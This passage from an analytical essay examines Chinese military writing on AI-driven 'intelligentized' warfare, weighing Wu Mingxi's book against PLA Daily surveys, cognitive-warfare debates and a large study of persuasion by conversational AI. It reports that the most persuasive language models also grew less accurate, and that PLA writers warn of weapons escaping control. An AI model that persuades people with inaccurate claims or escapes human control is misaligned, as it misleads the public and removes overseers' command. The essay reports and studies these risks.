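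Zhu also calls for breakthroughs in hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems. This fits poorly with the idea that China hopes to replace conventional war with control of minds. The article is also a set of recommendations rather than a report of what the PLA already does. Zhu says the PLA must gather huge amounts of combat data and should use algorithms to draw up the best plans.

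Takagi questions whether control of the will is feasible. He compares it with the theory of Giulio Douhet, the Italian general who argued in the 1920s that bombing cities would terrify citizens into demanding peace. Takagi says no country surrendered because of strategic bombing in the Second World War. That is debatable, since Japan surrendered days after the atomic bombs, but years of heavy bombing did not break Germany's or Britain's will. Takagi leaves open whether AI will resemble Douhet's bomber or the tank, which transformed war once the German army had worked out how to use it.

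### Is there a cognitive domain?

A review in Small Wars Journal finds no common understanding of cognitive warfare more than a decade after the PLA introduced the concept, and no agreement that a human or cognitive domain exists. The French officer François du Cluzel tried to distinguish it from psychological warfare by saying that psychological warfare changes what people think, while cognitive warfare changes how they reason. The review casts doubt on whether this distinction is valid or useful. A false report that makes generals suspicious of every later report seems to change both what they think and how they reason.

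The definitions also differ on violence. The review's starting definition covers tailored messages and nonviolent methods, so it would exclude the robot in the leader's bedroom. Some Chinese writers want to build psychological pressure into "hard destruction", such as strikes on headquarters and early-warning systems. Almost any act of war changes what somebody thinks, and if the cognitive domain includes all such acts, the term is too broad to help an army decide what to buy or whom to train.

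Takagi wants the United States and its allies to recognise the domain formally, to raise awareness and attract resources. By contrast, *La guerre cognitive* (2023), from the French army's doctrine centre (CDEC), calls the concept's usefulness "relatively insignificant" because of the lack of a clear definition, neglect of how people process information and uneven results.

The review's complaint is narrower, since it takes the threat seriously and argues that new communication tools increase it. Attacks on the mind can do harm whether or not the mind counts as a domain. For example, a captain misled by a false radar picture can lose the ship. But without an agreed definition, people can claim success for almost anything, from a popular hashtag to a surrender.

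### Evidence that minds and decisions change

To change a decision, a message has to reach people, change what they believe and then change what they do. The best experiments measure the change in belief. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive AI with a control group.

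The AI models moved opinion by about 9 points on average, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by about 16. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, about 40 per cent of the original shift remained.

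These are large effects for a short conversation, but tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point on average. This counts against Takagi's claim that influencing cognition requires large amounts of detailed personal information. He points to China's collection of records on 21.5 million people from the American government's personnel office and 383 million from a hotel chain. Such records may be more useful for blackmailing individuals or exposing spies than for persuading a population.

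The experiment also made persuasion easier than it would be in a war. Participants had agreed to take part and paid attention to the AI, while most people scroll past a stranger's post. They weren't hearing counterarguments from a rival network at the same time. Moving a slider on a survey has no serious consequences, unlike deserting from an army or voting for surrender.

Taiwan is the closest thing to a field test. Small Wars Journal reports Taiwanese research that found Beijing's continued pressure hasn't been very effective, and Taiwan's voters chose presidents Beijing opposed in 2020 and 2024. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because nobody knows how people would have voted without Beijing's campaigns. Chen Yen-ming and Chung Chih-huang, two Taiwanese naval officers, look for effects in polls and online opinion from 2020 to 2023. But Russia invaded Ukraine and China held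 large exercises around Taiwan during those years, so a change in Taiwanese views of the United States could have several causes.

Much of that record also predates good generative AI. Naganuma says language is a weakness in both Chinese and Russian campaigns, and warns that the PLA would become much harder to counter if it used generative AI to overcome that weakness. Today's models write fluently in many languages, so past failures in Taiwan are a poor guide to the next campaign.

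Attacks on commanders would be easier to test. An army could run the same war game with many staffs, give a random half of them doctored reports and compare their decisions. There is already good historical evidence that deceiving commanders works. In 1944 the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to convince German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais, and Germany held divisions there for weeks after the Normandy invasion. Historians could later trace the effect through German records. Claims that AI can control a whole nation's will don't yet have comparable evidence.

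## How analysts outside China have read the book

Very few analysts outside China have written about Wu's book. Two English-language studies clearly cite it, and each uses it for a single point. Much more research covers Chinese military writing in general, and it can help readers judge how typical Wu's subjects and opinions are.

### Two citations

Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, cited the book in one footnote of a 2021 article for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. She cited it alongside a 2019 book by Shi Haiming and Jia Zhenzhen on how AI disrupts future warfare, to support the claim that the range of books on the subject illustrates the PLA's interest in it. In the article, she argued that the PLA wants to overtake the American military by seizing the initiative in the current technological change, and that it will probably go about this differently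 because its strategic culture, organisation and operational needs differ.

She neither endorses nor disputes Wu's claims. Even her modest claim needs some care, because Wu is a weapons researcher and a defence-industry press published his book, which is therefore more direct evidence of the industry's interest than of the army's. The PLA newspaper's decision to print his article in July 2020 is better evidence for her point.

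Puranen and Kukkola draw on the content of the book. They collected Chinese books, journal articles and newspaper commentaries from January 2014 to October 2024, marked the references to AI and sorted them into themes. From these themes they distilled five "core assumptions" about intelligentized warfare:

1. Armies will use more unmanned weapons, and these will become more autonomous.
2. AI will run through the operation system, where it will connect sensors to weapons and help commanders decide.
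3. Changing mixtures of people and small machines will gradually replace units built around expensive ships and aircraft.
4. War will expand into the cognitive domain, and armies will compete for supremacy of intelligence.
5. States will combine fighting with economic, cyber and psychological pressure, which they will also use in peacetime.

A sixth assumption, which connects the others, is that AI changes the nature of military power and gives China a chance to leap ahead of the United States.

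Wu's book comes in under the fourth assumption. Puranen and Kukkola cite "Wu, 2020a, pp. 331-348" for an account of how an army gains supremacy of intelligence. It needs better algorithms than its enemy, better and more plentiful data, and a way to disturb the thinking of the people in the enemy's operation system. Their reference list identifies the work as 智能化战争：AI军事畅想, so this is certainly Wu Mingxi. (The Wu who wrote with a colleague named Li in 2021 is someone else.)

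They cite two other Chinese authors for the same passage, so a reader can't tell which of the three ingredients come from Wu. Because they look for shared assumptions, they will notice Wu where he agrees with his colleagues but may pass over anything unusual in his book. They also don't say how many writers hold each assumption, so it is hard to tell a near-consensus from a popular opinion.

Independent reviews of the Routledge edition are scarcer still, if there are any. Booksellers and libraries list the book, and the praise that accompanies it comes from six Chinese colleagues. One of them, Sun Fuchun, calls it a "pioneering work" in China's research on intelligent war. Foreign analysts haven't treated it as one, and part of the reason may be that the book is easy to miss. It goes by at least three English titles, including *Intelligent Wars*, the one the endorsers use.

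### How typical is Wu?

Wu's choice of subjects is fairly conventional. Four of the five core assumptions have obvious counterparts in his chapters on unmanned operations, joint operations, cognitive confrontation and the gray zone. Even his hope for less bloody wars has a precedent. Puranen and Kukkola report that Pang Hongliang foresaw great powers fighting mainly with robots at sea or in deserts, far from cities.

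Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey for CNA, an American research organisation, is the best comparison on the role of people. It covers 52 articles that six official Chinese outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers expected people to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. A minority thought that machines would eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex for humans.

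Many in the majority seemed to draw on the teaching of Marx and Mao that people decide wars. They argued that machines will always need human designers, that war is a contest of wills between people, and that machines lack human ingenuity. The point about designers is weak, since a missile also needs designers, but its designers don't command it. The point about ingenuity depends on how good the machines are, and they have improved greatly since 2020. The Maoist background also makes the majority view safer to publish, so the survey may understate how many Chinese officers privately agree with the minority.

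Wu's term "hybrid intelligence" puts him near the majority, though some in the minority could also use the term to describe the years before machines take over.

The survey ends in 2020, before language models such as ChatGPT became widely known. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, covers the period just afterwards. The same Japanese colonel who had called control of the enemy's will the core of intelligentized warfare now went through about 370 articles on military theory, everything of that kind in *PLA Daily* in 2023. AI or intelligentization came up in 132 of them. He identified four main uses:

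| Expected use of AI | Articles |
|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 |
| Situational awareness | 10 |

These numbers fit poorly with his earlier claim. Cognitive operations appear in about a tenth of the articles on AI, and decision-making in almost three times as many. Article counts are only a rough guide to a subject's importance, and secrecy might keep some more aggressive ideas out of a newspaper. Still, the count suggests that most PLA writers are more interested in helping their own commanders think than in controlling the enemy's commanders. Wu's table of contents lists cognitive confrontation as one of eight applications, which looks closer to the usual Chinese view than the theory Takagi took from Pang does.

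Some of the articles describe how AI could take over decisions in three phases. In the first, a language model that has studied past wars would answer a commander's questions about similar cases. In the second, it would write reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. The writers cite AI's high scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad as evidence that this is coming. That was weak evidence in 2023, because an exam has clear questions and no enemy trying to falsify them. Since then, however, AI agents have learned to carry out long, open-ended tasks.

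Takagi found that PLA writers warn about weapons that escape control, biased training data, accidental first strikes and crises that develop faster than politicians can respond. Some also explain that military data are particularly ill-suited to machine learning, because reconnaissance produces huge amounts of unlabelled data and the enemy deliberately mixes false signals with real ones.

The writers warn of false data and runaway weapons but remain optimistic, partly because they expect AI to create a form of war in which old problems no longer matter. They compare this change to early twentieth-century London, where some 300,000 horses left manure in the streets until cars made the problem disappear. The analogy doesn't fit the dangers they warn about, because cars removed a problem caused by horses, while false data and runaway weapons are problems of AI itself. The accidents and pollution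 that came with cars would be a better comparison.

Engineers are more specific about what doesn't work yet. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discuss obstacles. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, and defence-industry researchers wrote 16. Those researchers are the closest any of these surveys comes to a sample of Wu's professional peers.

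Some of the obstacles would trouble any army, such as keeping networks secure, maintaining communications in a major war and building AI that its users can trust. Others seem particularly serious for the PLA. The writers worry about how it collects and manages military data, about China's ability to make high-end sensors, and about weak standards and testing. Many also fear that the PLA is still behind the American military. Bresnick had to infer some of this, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. When a writer recommended that China develop some technology, he took this as a sign that China lacked it. That is reasonable, although writers also recommend technologies to get funding for their own institutes.

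Compared with this literature, Wu's book seems typical in its subjects and unusual mainly in trying to fit them all into one system. Routledge and the endorsers stress the promise of intelligent war, but publishers and friends have an obvious reason to do so. Their descriptions are a poor guide to whether Wu is more optimistic than many of his peers, or to how many doubts he expresses in the text.

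### The promise to commanders

Whether humans or AI should make decisions in war has become a more pressing question since Wu wrote. On 31 December 2024, a *PLA Daily* article said that AI should enhance human decision-makers and never replace them. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports the article's reasoning that commanders can respond creatively to a changing situation, while AI works within limits that its algorithms set in advance and rarely produces anything original.

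Such assurances have become more common. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keywords to search more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles that explicitly reserve the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles on AI of any kind rose from 967 to 2,513. The assurance therefore appeared in about 5 per cent of articles on AI in 2018 and 6 per cent in 2025. Most of the increase comes from the newspaper publishing more about AI, and the PLA's position has been stable.

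The PLA now has fewer experienced commanders. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which controls the PLA, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Only one of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022 remains, and he made his career in discipline inspection. Lim points out the contradiction that the PLA insists experienced commanders are irreplaceable while its leader is removing them.

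Sam Bresnick and two colleagues offered one explanation in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. They concluded from thousands of PLA procurement requests that China's military AI is further along than most observers think, and that its leaders may want decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim finds almost no support for this idea in the newspaper. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found none in their earlier sample, in which no article proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", a PLA slogan about officers who can't judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises.

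The purchases and the assurances could easily coexist, though Lim treats them as conflicting. A system that drafts and ranks plans can compensate for the inexperience of an officer who still signs the order. The PLA could therefore strictly keep its promise even if software did most of the planning.

Lim's argument about data is more troubling for a theory like Wu's. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear in Xi's purges have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI trained on their reports will learn the exaggerations. The leadership knows that units falsify reports, since new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* has also printed some 340 articles on data and data quality in military AI, but Lim found none that connects the subject to falsified reports. He says this may be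 because nobody has noticed the connection, or only because nobody can blame the purges in print.

The problem would be smaller for AI that works mostly from sensors, such as target-recognition software, but serious for systems that use reports on personnel, supplies and training. It would also affect Wu's nine-dimensional criteria. If units score themselves, frightened officers could inflate the scores and make the PLA look intelligentized long before it is.

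### A more authoritative text

In August 2020, as Wu's lecture series was ending, the PLA's National Defense University released a revised *Science of Military Strategy*. Both works discuss deterrence, the control of war and new technology, but the textbook has a far better claim to represent the PLA because Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang led its drafting team and the university trains senior colonels and higher-ranking officers. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), the American researcher Joel Wuthnow calls such volumes "doctrinal teaching materials". They aren't doctrine in the strict sense, but their authors probably had access to secret documents, including the military strategic guidelines.

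Wuthnow compares the new edition with the 2017 one. The revisers say in a postscript that they wanted to keep up with the shift from informatized to intelligentized war. They added a passage on the rapid development of military intelligentization, and most of the chapters on the individual services now call for intelligentized capabilities. But the book grew only from 442 to 452 pages, and its one new chapter is about logistics. Wuthnow concludes that the new edition is "not a fundamental rethinking" of China's strategy.

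Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees the same textbook as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Wuthnow's reading is more convincing because he shows what the revisers changed and what they kept. In the key new sentence, they write that the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars" are becoming more apparent. This wording suggests that the PLA still expects to fight informationized wars, but with more AI.

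This is a smaller claim than Wu's, and closer to that of Jia and Wang, the Chinese academics who deny that AI brings a new stage of war. But the postscript accepts that the form of war is shifting. Wu's hope of a leap also appears in the textbook, which Puranen and Kukkola cite for the belief that China could challenge American dominance even if it had intelligentized only a small share of its forces. Still, Wu builds a whole theory around a stage that the textbook treats as a growing tendency.

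Even the textbook that the PLA uses to teach its senior officers has limits as evidence. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has published a translation, and the institute's *In Their Own Words* describes the textbook as a "capstone document" on current Chinese strategy. But *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, also from the institute, warns that it is "not a bible" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. If analysts can't measure the textbook's influence, they can hardly assume that Wu's book has much.

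### What such a book can show

Wu's book is still useful as one source in a larger collection, particularly because it covers so many subjects. RAND (2023), an American research organisation, drew on many Chinese texts about psychological warfare and accepted that none was authoritative alone. Together, they showed the broad outlines of Chinese thinking, including where writers agree and where they compete.

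The book can also correct foreign readers' assumptions. The Pentagon's 2021 report on China defined intelligentized warfare as the wider use of AI and other technologies, and War on the Rocks criticised that definition for leaving out the cognitive domain. Wu's table of contents alone shows that Chinese writers include this domain.

Bresnick adds that authors who write for other Chinese experts are unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose, because their readers would notice. This is a reason to trust the Chinese edition of Wu's book more than the English one, which has foreign readers and different examples, though the Chinese edition could still contain honest mistakes. Bresnick also warns that writers outside the PLA may not know about secret systems, while those inside may not be free to discuss them, and that censors can remove material from what both groups write. He therefore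 makes no claim about how much influence these writers have.

A country's military theory can be a poor guide to how it will fight, as Russia's was before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Puranen and Kukkola, many Russian theorists had argued that information and psychological pressure were replacing armed struggle as the defining element of war. The Russian armed forces kept preparing for conventional and nuclear war, and then invaded with tanks and artillery.

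Analysts can also misread Chinese texts because Chinese authors often write about other countries. They usually describe the United States as the leader in intelligentized warfare, and some of their ideas closely resemble American projects to link every sensor and weapon in one network. A passage about swarms may therefore describe what the author expects from the Americans. An American analyst who reads it as a Chinese plan, and recommends more American swarms in response, helps bring about what the author expected.

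Wu's book shows which ideas about doctrine were circulating in 2020, but not which ones the PLA adopted. It is weaker evidence about budgets. Procurement requests are much better evidence there, since they at least show what the PLA is trying to buy. The requests that Bresnick and his colleagues studied include AI for targeting, cyber operations and tracking submarines. The book shows almost nothing about the intentions of China's leaders, because there is no sign that they consulted Wu or that he knew their plans.

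Influence would be easier to detect than intention. Most of Wu's themes are too common to trace, but his ten transformations and nine-dimensional criteria are distinctive. If they appeared in a later edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, in PLA training standards or in the specifications for a new command system, that would be good evidence that somebody in the PLA had used the book.
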